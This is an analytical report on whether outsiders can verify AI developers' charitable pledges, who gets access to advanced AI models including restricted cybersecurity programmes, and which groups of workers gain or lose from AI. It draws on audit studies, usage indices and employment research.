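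The sum depends partly on a baseline that Anthropic had not published. Each time the company's value rises 50% above that baseline, its board may add another 2% of the shares, but it doesn't have to. Anthropic's market value in early December was about $1.5 trillion, according to cash.ch's *Presse*. If the baseline is the May 2026 valuation of about $960 billion, which put the original 5% at $48 billion, that is just enough to allow one addition, worth some $30 billion. If the baseline is above $1 trillion, the board can't add any shares yet.

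The founders' pledge is even less legally binding. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that Anthropic's share filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, with uncertain timing and recipients. She valued it at $79.4 billion, based on the founders' roughly 1.69 billion shares and the last private share price. At $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic sold shares in November, the pledge would be worth about $112 billion, assuming the founders sold none of their own. This increase of about 40% comes from the higher share price and isn't evidence that any charity received money.

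The pledge is also narrower than some descriptions of it. Boston 25 News, carrying an Associated Press story, reported that the founders had pledged 80% of their wealth, whereas the filing refers to 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic. Checking the pledge would also require a starting date, because a founder who sells half of his shares and then gives away 80% of the rest has donated only 40% of his original shares.

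Anthropic says that about 20% of the company is now pledged to public benefit, including earlier pledges. If that total includes the founders' shares, it combines a promise the company made with promises that individuals can withdraw, so it is not a single commitment.

The transfer stage is easier to observe now that Anthropic is a listed company. US rules require directors and senior officers to report gifts of shares within two business days, so the public should learn fairly quickly when Dario Amodei gives shares away. A founder who is neither a director nor a senior officer does not have to report gifts, and a report may not name the recipient.

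After that, the founder's choice of vehicle determines what outsiders can see. A private foundation must list its grants and pay out roughly 5% a year. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. It has no minimum payout, and the charity lists its grants without matching them to donors. A founder could therefore keep the pledge in full, with a public record of every gift, while the money stayed in such an account for decades. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are smaller than these pledges, but several hundred million dollars has apparently reached recipients, whereas the people who promised Anthropic shares still hold most of them.

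### Who decides how much is owed?

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a more exact promise in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI developer would sign a binding contract to give away part of any profit that was very large compared with the world economy, well before it earned such a profit. Signing would cost little at first, because any one company is unlikely to earn that much. The terms would also be easier to agree on before anyone knew which company would have to pay.

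The share rises in steps, like income tax. With the rates that O'Keefe and colleagues used as an illustration, a company would owe each year:

- nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output
- 20% of profit between 1% and 10%
- 50% of profit above 10%

Suppose that world output is $120 trillion and a developer makes a profit of $2 trillion. The 0.1% threshold is then $0.12 trillion and the 1% threshold is $1.2 trillion. The company owes

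0.01 × (1.2 − 0.12) + 0.20 × (2.0 − 1.2) = 0.0108 + 0.16 = $0.1708 trillion,

or about $171 billion.

Now suppose that the company books $0.5 trillion of the same profit in an affiliate that never signed the contract. Its own profit is $1.5 trillion, and it owes

0.01 × (1.2 − 0.12) + 0.20 × (1.5 − 1.2) = 0.0108 + 0.06 = $0.0708 trillion,

or about $71 billion. The company has moved a quarter of its profit and cut its payment by almost three-fifths, because all the profit it moved was in the 20% band. Nothing about its real business has changed.

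| How the contract counts $2 trillion of profit | Sum owed |
|---|---|
| As one group | $170.8 billion |
| $0.5 trillion in an affiliate that did not sign | $70.8 billion |
| $0.5 trillion in an affiliate that signed but is assessed separately | $74.6 billion |
| Four signatories with $0.5 trillion each, assessed separately | $15.2 billion |

Getting the affiliate to sign hardly helps if the contract assesses each company separately. The contract needs to count the profit of every business under common control, and it has to define control. As Anthropic's share classes showed, whoever owns most of a company's shares may not control it. Even with a good definition, a group could reduce its profit by charging high rents between its own companies or making large payments to executives, so somebody would also have to audit the deductions.

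The measure of world output matters just as much. Economists can convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates or adjust it for local prices. The adjusted total is much larger because prices are lower in poor countries. If it were $200 trillion, the 1% threshold would rise to $2 trillion and the company in the example would owe only $18 billion. If the contract said only "world output", the parties could end up in court over the difference of more than $150 billion.

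Anthropic would owe nothing under the clause today, because it made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 and the clause applies only to annual profits above $120 billion. A pledge of shares can pay out much sooner and doesn't require a definition of profit. The clause's advantage is that a company that has signed it can't decide each year whether to give.

### What happened to school grants in Uganda

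Research on public spending shows that money can disappear before it reaches the intended recipient, even when the payer's accounts are accurate. In the early 1990s, Uganda's government paid primary schools a fixed grant per pupil for costs other than wages, which it sent through district officials. In *Local Capture*, Reinikka and Svensson (2004) surveyed 250 schools and compared what the central government had released for 1991 to 1995 with what the schools recorded receiving.

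On average the schools received 13% of the money, and most received nothing. The government's accounts would not have shown the loss, because the government had sent the grants. Schools in better-off communities received a larger share, probably because they had more power to insist on it.

This method is called a public expenditure tracking survey. It works because the payer and the recipient keep separate records, and because the recipient has little reason to hide a missing payment.

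The government then began publishing the grants in newspapers so that head teachers and parents could see what their districts had received. By 2001 schools were getting more than 80% of their money. In *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (2005), Reinikka and Svensson found that losses fell more in schools close to a newspaper outlet, and that head teachers at those schools knew more about the grant rules.

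This is fairly good evidence that information helped, but which schools were near a newspaper wasn't random. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, pointed out that Uganda reformed its schools and public finances over the same years, so the newspapers may have been only part of the cause.

### Do audits or local people catch more theft?

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Some villages learned before construction that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. In other villages, Olken increased local participation through invitations to public meetings and anonymous comment forms.

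He measured theft without relying on the villages' accounts. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the roads contained, and the research team collected local prices and wages. The team also built short test roads to learn how much sand and gravel builders normally lose. The missing money was the gap between the official cost and the engineers' estimate of the cost.

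Where no audit was promised, almost 28% of spending on the roads was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, to close to a fifth. It also increased the hiring of project officials' relatives, perhaps because favouritism is harder to prove than a false invoice. Inviting more villagers to meetings had little effect on average.

The results from Uganda and Indonesia can seem to conflict on whether to rely on local people. They probably differ because a Ugandan head teacher could compare one published number with one bank deposit, while an Indonesian villager would have needed to know how much gravel was under the road.

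### When both sides report the same payment

Oil, gas and mining companies pay governments large sums that citizens seldom see. More than 50 countries have adopted the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, a standard under which companies report what they paid and governments report what they received. In the standard's classic procedure, an independent administrator compares the two sets of figures and investigates the differences.

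Nigeria's experience shows both the value and the limits of this method. Nigeria's branch of the initiative examined payments by a gas company, Nigeria LNG, to the state oil company. Its audit for 2013 found that the gas company had paid about $12.9 billion in dividends and loan repayments since 2005, and the state oil company confirmed receiving it. The auditors then looked one stage further and found no evidence that the oil company had passed the money on to the account that Nigeria's federal, state and local governments share, a problem that comparing the two companies' figures would not have revealed.

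It is less clear whether matching payments improves how a country is run. Sovacool, Walter and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse*, studied the first 16 countries to comply fully with the standard. On most measures of governance and development, those countries did no better after complying than before, and no better than other countries. Countries that join may differ from those that don't, so the study can't rule out a benefit. But publishing figures isn't enough if nobody can act on them.

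### Which conditions carry over to AI?

Matching payment records is the easiest method to apply to AI. An auditor could ask the OpenAI Foundation for a list of the payments it made, ask recipients for a list of the payments they received, and compare the two. Public tax returns can't fully replace this, because most American charities publish the total donations they receive but not their donors' names.

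The auditor wouldn't need to contact every recipient. Suppose 10 of the 163 grants announced in October 2026 never arrived. If the auditor picked 30 recipients at random and asked for bank records, the chance of finding at least one missing grant would be about 88%. The auditor, not the Foundation, would have to choose the sample. Small diversions inside one organisation would still go undetected, as happened in Nigeria until someone followed the money further.

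The Ugandan method works only if recipients know how much they are owed. A head teacher could multiply the number of pupils by the grant per pupil. A nonprofit with an award letter also knows what it is owed, so it can complain if the money doesn't come. A worker who lost a job to AI has no comparable figure from the $25 billion commitment or from Anthropic's fund, and so can't know whether anything is missing. If Anthropic makes direct payments to such workers, it could fix this by publishing who qualifies and how much each person should get.

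Engineers in Indonesia could dig up a road to check how money had been spent. Some AI-related grants also produce something an outsider can inspect, such as a public health dataset or a working forecast service for farmers. But a grant for AI safety research may produce only a paper, and one for "resilience" may produce meetings. An auditor can confirm that people did such work but can hardly measure its value in dollars. Whether anyone ended up better off is a separate question, and answering it requires a comparison group.

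The auditors in Indonesia also had the government's backing, and Ugandan parents could confront an official they knew. People waiting for money from an AI developer often have nobody to confront. The strength of a pledge therefore depends heavily on whether someone can demand payment. The founders' pledge gives nobody that right, and the $25 billion commitment sets no deadline, so a regulator can't say it is late. A signed windfall clause would be stronger if it named a recipient with the right to sue and to inspect the group's accounts.

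## Can it be shown who has access to advanced AI and who is shut out?

Access to AI leaves far more records than grants do, but almost all of them belong to the developers and describe people who have access. Someone who couldn't open an account, or couldn't afford one, usually appears in no record. This makes it fairly easy to show that a country or group has some access, but much harder to show that people are shut out or why.

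### Four meanings of access

"Access" can mean that a system is legally available to someone, that they can afford it, that they use it, or that they can use its strongest version. A claim of wide access may be true in one of these senses and false in another.

Legal availability does not always match actual access. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic has never officially sold Claude in China, yet in February 2026 the company accused three Chinese developers of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Americans lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the order against foreign nationals, although they were still legally entitled to use both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

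Being able to afford a model is different from being allowed to buy it. In April 2026, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, at $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) that a customer sends and $125 per million that the model writes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 for the newest version, about two-thirds less. An organisation that Anthropic has not approved still cannot buy it at the lower price.

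Mythos 5.2 also shows why access to the strongest version of a model needs to be checked separately. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, Anthropic's general-release version, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. The two score almost the same on a test of scientific research, 75.3% and 74.6%. Anthropic publishes only the Mythos score for cybersecurity tests. Anthropic could truthfully say that the public can use its best model for most purposes, but not for everything the model can do.

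### What developers can see in their own logs

Anthropic's Economic Index is the most detailed public account of how people use one developer's system. To make it, Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer set questions about anonymised conversations, such as whether each was for work, study or personal use. According to The Decoder, the edition based on February 2026 data covers one million conversations from the Claude website and the interface other companies use to build on Claude.

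To compare countries, Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. A score of 1 means that people there use Claude as much as their numbers would predict. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic reported these scores:

| Country | Score |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

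Richer countries generally had much higher Claude use per person. India accounted for 5.8% of all Claude use in November 2025, according to Anthropic, more than any country except the United States, so a ranking by total use would have hidden its low use per person.

OpenAI has published similar work in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), written by its staff and outside economists. The study used software to classify a large sample of messages so that no person had to read them. It estimated that about 700 million people, or roughly 10% of the world's adults, used ChatGPT each week by July 2025, and found that use was growing faster in poorer countries than in rich ones. The two companies' figures are hard to combine because they count different things and neither company can tell which of its users also use the other's product.

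Outsiders can recalculate Anthropic's scores from the grouped data it publishes. They can't check whether Claude classified the conversations correctly or whether each one came from the country recorded, because only Anthropic has the transcripts and connection records. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) changed how it samples conversations and added a new classifier, so an apparent change in use from earlier editions may come partly from these changes in method.

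### Working out a score

Suppose a country has 2% of the world's working-age people and 0.5% of recorded use. Its score is

0.5% ÷ 2% = 0.25.

Now suppose half of the country's users appear to be elsewhere, perhaps because they connect through a virtual private network, which hides where traffic comes from. The recorded 0.5% then comes only from the other half. If both halves use the system equally, the country's true share is about 1%, and its true score is about 0.5. The recorded data would therefore show a shortfall of three-quarters when the true shortfall is about half.

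The misplaced use also raises some other country's score. If all of it were counted in a small country with 0.1% of the world's working-age people, it would add 5 points to that country's score, more than Singapore's whole score. This doesn't show that Singapore's score is wrong, but a little misplaced traffic affects the score of a small, well-connected country far more than that of a large one, so the highest scores in such a ranking deserve more suspicion than those in the middle.

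A country may also score low because its people prefer ChatGPT or a local model, not because they are shut out. The scores are relative, so if use grew faster elsewhere, Nigeria's score could fall even while Nigerians used Claude more every month.

### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft estimates how many people use generative AI, whichever company makes it. It starts with anonymised data about which websites and apps people use on its own platforms, then scales this up to represent each country's working-age population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts use at 17.8% of the world's working-age people, up from 16.3% in the previous quarter. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 70.1%, while the United States came 21st with 31.3%.

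These estimates are weakest where exclusion is probably worst. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that when Microsoft has too little data on a country, that country gets the average for its region. This affects much of Sub-Saharan Africa, where several countries have identical figures. If one of them blocked every major chatbot, its figure could still match its neighbour's. Coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is also limited.

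Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the estimate, which covers selected websites and apps, also leaves out AI built into other software. This omission affects rich countries more. An accountant whose spreadsheet program drafts formulas with AI might not count as a user.

Researchers outside Microsoft can download the results but can't repeat the work without the company's usage data. They can still compare the results with surveys, and this comparison is useful in the United States.

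### Why American surveys give such different answers

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a special set of AI questions in that survey, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. The Real-Time Population Survey covers individuals rather than firms, and the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) gives its results up to November 2025.

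| Source | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| Census Bureau data, weighted by employees | Workers whose firm uses AI, whether or not they do | 32% |
| Microsoft | Working-age people who used a generative AI product | 31.3% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Adults who use it outside work | 50% |

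Most of these figures are compatible. The first row counts every firm equally, so a bakery with two staff counts as much as a bank with 200,000. Employees may also use a chatbot at work when their employer hasn't adopted one. Microsoft's 31.3% is harder to reconcile with the survey's 50%, because Microsoft's figure is later and should, if anything, be higher. People may overstate their use in surveys, and Microsoft may miss some use. The survey is probably the better guide to whether Americans have used generative AI at all, because it doesn't depend on which company's software they have.

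Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts Census data up to 9 August 2026. Roughly one-fifth of the smallest firms used AI, compared with more than one-third of the largest. In the working paper, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer parts of the business.

Survey results also depend on wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". Since then it has asked whether the firm used AI in any business function. A chart that joined the old answers to the new ones would show a jump caused partly by the change in wording.

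A major advantage of surveys is that others can repeat them. A university that doubts the Census Bureau's results can ask a new sample of firms the same question, but nobody can draw a second sample of Anthropic's conversations without Anthropic's help.

### Why the excluded are hard to see

People who never gain access to an AI system don't appear in its usage logs, and neither do some of the people who use it. Thirty pupils who share a teacher's account look like one user. If a company in London builds an app on Claude and sells it in Ghana, Anthropic deals with the company and may never learn where the app's customers live. People can also download an openly released model and run it on their own machines, and its developer gets no record of this.

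All three make a group look more excluded than it is. Fraudulent accounts can make a group look less excluded than it is. The 24,000 that Anthropic complained about might look like 24,000 users in their stated countries, although Anthropic attributed them to three companies.

When a group barely appears in the data, an outsider can't tell whether its members are legally barred from using AI, can't afford it, aren't interested, or use it where nobody counts them. Anthropic has begun surveying people about how AI affects their work, but a survey that recruited only Claude users would not solve this problem.

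### Household surveys and test purchases

A household survey starts from a list of homes or people instead of a list of accounts, so it can include people who have never used AI. It can also record why people don't use it. There is a much stronger case for counting someone as shut out if they can't pay, or if the model handles their language badly, than if they tried a chatbot and disliked it.

To measure AI use in a small minority, a national survey of 1,000 people would have to deliberately recruit extra members of that minority. If the survey finds that 12% of people use AI, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. But a minority that makes up 3% of the population would have only about 30 members in an ordinary sample, and the margin for them would be roughly 12 points. That is too wide to tell whether they use AI at twice the national rate or hardly at all.

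Test purchases can show what a developer actually offers. An investigator could recruit people in ten countries to try to open an account, pay with a local card, and give the model the same set of tasks. The testers would record the price, the model they received, and anything it refused. They should live in those countries, because a tester in Paris who pretends to be in Nairobi won't find out whether Kenyan bank cards work. They also shouldn't reveal that they are testers, or the developer could give them better service than everyone else.

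Two customers can pay for the same product and get different help, depending on their tasks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed some cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic expected to redirect some legitimate work too. Such restrictions don't appear on a price list and may not be public at all. The Next Web reports that Anthropic apologised for an undisclosed restriction on Fable 5, then disclosed it but kept it in place.

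An investigator can make a test purchase to find out what a determined buyer can get, and run a survey to find out how many people get it. Both are needed to tell whether people are shut out or few have tried to get access.

### What would it cost to record who the users are?

A developer could check for exclusion in its own logs if it knew each user's nationality, ethnicity, religion and income. Collecting this information would be dangerous because a thief could steal the records, or a government could demand them in order to find or exclude the people in them.

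In June, Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users because it didn't know which users were foreign. Developers may be better able to tell next time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI companies and their customers now need to consider internal controls for assessing users' nationality. Anthropic had separately changed its privacy policy so that it could ask for a government-issued ID "in certain circumstances", and Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* describes the outrage that followed.

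Some ways of studying groups are less intrusive. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers guessed users' gender from first names and linked some users to job records inside a secure system that released only group results. But names are a poor guide to income or religion. For sensitive traits, an independent household survey is usually the safest choice because nobody has to connect a person's answers to an account or a conversation.

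### Restricted release

Restricted programmes need separate treatment because the developer openly and deliberately shuts people out, so the dispute is over whether it chose the participants fairly.

The security case for restriction is strong. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker with the model could exploit such flaws before anyone repaired them, so Anthropic first gave it to organisations that maintain important software to let them start on repairs. By June its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Most of these figures come from Anthropic, but other experts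 can check some of the flaws, which the company described in detail after the software's maintainers had fixed them.

Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so early access is valuable, and those left out might have little time to prepare.

The public knows much more about the criteria for admission than about the decisions on who gets in. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its partner list with three levels of access that anyone eligible can apply for, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. The help pages for OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, explain many of the requirements.

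| Programme | Who got in | Published criteria | What is public about refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to June 2026 | 11 named partners and about 190 unnamed organisations | Importance of their software, and security requirements | Nothing in Anthropic's announcements |
| Cyber Verification Program, from October 2026 | No list or count on the programme's page | Identity, evidence of security work, protected accounts; more for higher levels | Applicants may try again after seven days |
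| OpenAI's Daybreak, individual access | People who pass verification | Paid plan, identity check, age 18 or over, physical security key, eligible region | Support staff can't explain the checks or overturn the result |

For Glasswing's June expansion, Anthropic disclosed the new partners' industries, the number of countries (more than 15) and its reason for choosing them, but not their names. The reason was that a successful attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Some companies announce their own admission, and *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports one such announcement. These announcements are an incomplete record, because a security company gains customers by saying it has access and has good reason not to disclose a rejection.

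It is also hard to judge fairness from the number admitted without knowing how many applied. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of that group. Axios found that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and noted that selective access also lets developers make money from models too dangerous to sell openly. Both facts are good reasons to want an outside check, though neither proves favouritism.

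The later programmes are considerably more open. An individual researcher can now apply for Anthropic's lowest level, which includes Mythos models, and should normally hear back in two days. The highest level, for testing systems such as power grids, admits up to 25 people per organisation. Anthropic reviews every application for this level "in collaboration with the US government", so a European grid operator would have to trust both. The published rules don't specify whether the government can veto an applicant.

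OpenAI says it wants to use objective criteria so that legitimate defenders of all sizes can join its cyber defense program, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Outsiders can't confirm that the criteria are objective as long as the checks behind each decision stay private. Admission also doesn't guarantee access to the strongest version. At the lower level, Daybreak Blue, OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its flagship model, Astra. Users need the higher level, Daybreak Red, for Astra to refuse fewer requests, and they need a further approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber.

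Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Attackers could use a list of every approved organisation to choose whose accounts to steal, and full details of the identity checks would help them forge applications. Those reasons hardly apply to totals. Both companies could publish how many applications they received, approved and refused, grouped by country and size of organisation, with small groups merged so that nobody could identify an applicant.

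An auditor with confidential access could also compare approval rates among applicants who met the published criteria. Suppose 200 American and 200 foreign applicants met them, and the developer approved 180 of the Americans and 140 of the others. The gap between 90% and 70% would be far too large to attribute to chance. The developer might have a good explanation, such as intelligence about particular applicants, but it would have to show that explanation to the auditor. The auditor should also ask how many eligible people never applied because their region was closed to them, since they would not appear among the refusals.

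## Can anyone establish which groups gain or lose because of AI?

To establish which groups gained or lost because of AI, a researcher has to measure people's jobs, pay or health and estimate what these outcomes would have been without AI. Usage figures can't show who gained or lost, because a call-centre worker may have to use a chatbot that makes the job duller without raising the pay, while someone who has never used AI may lose work to it.

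Most disputes are about that second step. Nobody can observe the same young worker in a world without AI, so researchers have to compare that worker with people whom AI affected less.

### A worked example

The usual method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed over the same period. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 young people worked in customer service before AI arrived, and 900 do so three years later. Over the same three years, the number of young care assistants, whose work AI hardly affects, grew from 1,000 to 1,050. The estimated effect of AI on customer-service jobs is

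(900 − 1,000) − (1,050 − 1,000) = −150.

A simple before-and-after comparison would show a loss of only 100 jobs. The estimate is larger because it assumes that customer service would also have gained 50 jobs without AI. Economists call this assumption "parallel trends". They can check whether the two groups moved together before AI arrived, but they can't check whether the groups would have continued to do so without it.

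Suppose that customer-service teams also started working from home, and their managers stopped hiring beginners because they found it hard to train them remotely. If remote work removed 90 jobs and AI removed 60, the calculation still gives 150, and a researcher who had not thought of remote work would attribute all 150 lost jobs to AI.

One solution is to find a third job that people can do from home but AI can't do well, such as therapy.

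| Young workers (invented numbers) | Before | After | Change relative to care assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care assistants: little AI, little remote work | 1,000 | 1,050 | |
| Therapists: little AI, much remote work | 1,000 | 960 | −90 |
| Customer service: much AI, much remote work | 1,000 | 900 | −150 |

If the two effects add together, AI accounts for the remaining 60 jobs. This requires enough jobs like therapy to compare, and there are few.

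### The 19% gap for young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) is the best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment among young people. Their August 2026 update uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, up to June 2026. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.

The study ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to AI language models, then divided them into five groups. It compared people in the top two groups, whose jobs it calls "exposed", with people of the same age in the other three.

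Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in jobs exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed jobs. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed jobs would have ended with 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 in less exposed jobs. Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Most of the rest comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firing more of them.

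Older workers showed no comparable gap. The losses were also concentrated in jobs where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. This pattern is some of the better evidence that AI is responsible, because it is hard to see why another cause would produce it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their results descriptive, not causal. Employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut this to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cut it to 8, which they couldn't reliably distinguish from zero. The smaller figures are better estimates of AI's effect if graduates' jobs suffered for other reasons, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. But if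 AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of that effect.

The gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 in a large official household survey. Results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference elsewhere. The evidence that something happened to young office workers is therefore fairly strong, but applying the 19% to the whole economy would be unwise.

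Outsiders can download results for each occupation, but they can't see the payroll records. ADP, which also supports the researchers' laboratory at Stanford, may review the paper to protect confidential information.

### Is remote work the real cause?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work is the stronger explanation. Beginners learn from the people around them, and managers find it harder to supervise them at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has a reason to prefer experienced people.

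One study covered 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from 2017 to 2025 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. On its own, high exposure to AI predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers. High exposure to remote work predicted a similar fall. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. By 2025, about 1 in 20 hires of financial analysts had switched from a junior to a senior worker, compared with construction carpenters, who seldom work from home.

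Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, points out that the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT can't have caused that part of the decline, though it may have contributed to what followed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that adjusting for remote work alone reduces their 18-point gap only to 15 points. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of hires. The disagreement therefore probably comes more from the data than from the statistical methods. Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements, which cover more countries than the ADP payroll records but are weaker evidence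 of who is actually working.

A separate study by the economist Joshua Mask supports the remote-work explanation. He found lower earnings among new workers in jobs exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026). Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI, and their data end in 2025, before the gap in the ADP records most recently widened.

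### Why graduate unemployment may not settle it

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first when enough workplaces used AI for its effects to be visible. They used the Current Population Survey, the official monthly survey of American households, to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying.

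Unemployment among young graduates is always higher from June to August, so the study compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. It found no significant rise, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

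This result and the 19% gap can both be correct. A graduate who can't get a software job and works in a café instead is not unemployed. In the ADP comparison, however, that could mean one fewer person in exposed jobs and one more in the comparison group, both of which widen the gap. The graduate may well have lost income and prospects, but neither method measures that loss.

Unemployment has still varied, even with "no significant rise." According to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, the summer average has ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, which is enough variation to hide a modest effect.

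Comparing young graduates with young people without degrees could also miss harm that AI does to both groups. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen in both and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not to blame. But graduates who can't find professional work because of AI may compete for jobs that don't require a degree, which could raise unemployment among non-graduates too.

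### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If remote work is the main reason firms are hiring fewer beginners, firms that bring staff back to the office should start hiring beginners again, however much AI they use. If AI is the main reason, a firm should hire fewer beginners after adopting it, especially for the tasks AI takes over, regardless of where staff work.

To test this, researchers need to know when each firm adopted AI and remote work, and whom it employed before and after. ADP's records hide the firms' identities, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't add that information and compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and least in the states that use it least. But the states that use Claude most may also have more remote work, so the comparison doesn't settle the dispute.

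Lambert and Schindler had better evidence on remote work. They compared firms with similar mixes of jobs and found that those offering remote or hybrid posts in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* calls for equally detailed data on AI adoption.

Even those data could mislead, because firms choose when to adopt AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, a financial company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data. At the firms that spent most on AI, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. The economist Anders Humlum cites this as evidence against the idea that AI is destroying these jobs. The finding is useful, but fast-growing firms can afford more software and more staff, and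 the firms in the study might have hired even more people without AI.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment on managers at 1,435 German firms. They randomly assigned each manager to imagine needing extra capacity for either standardised or complex tasks. Managers assigned complex tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner than those assigned standardised tasks, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. This supports the idea that AI threatens the simple tasks beginners usually do more than it threatens beginners as such. But the scenario was hypothetical, and some managers may act differently when they have a real vacancy.

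### Output, profit and unpaid-for benefits

Measuring gains is just as difficult, partly because the group that gains may not be the one that uses AI. Suppose a translation firm adopts it, with these invented results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documents translated | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Price per document | $100 | $60 |
| Sales | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Staff pay | $70,000 | $55,000 |
| Fee to the AI developer | $0 | $5,000 |
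| Other costs | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The firm's output rose by half, but its sales fell by 10% and its owners made no more than before. Its staff lost $15,000. Customers gained the most, perhaps about $50,000, none of which appears in the firm's accounts. They saved $40,000 on the first 1,000 documents and gained perhaps another $10,000 from the extra 500, assuming the highest prices buyers would have paid for these were spread evenly between $60 and $100.

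*Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) claims that AI has raised productivity without matching wage growth and has helped shift income from workers to owners. Slower wage growth alone doesn't prove that owners took the difference, because competition can pass it to customers, as it did in the translation example.

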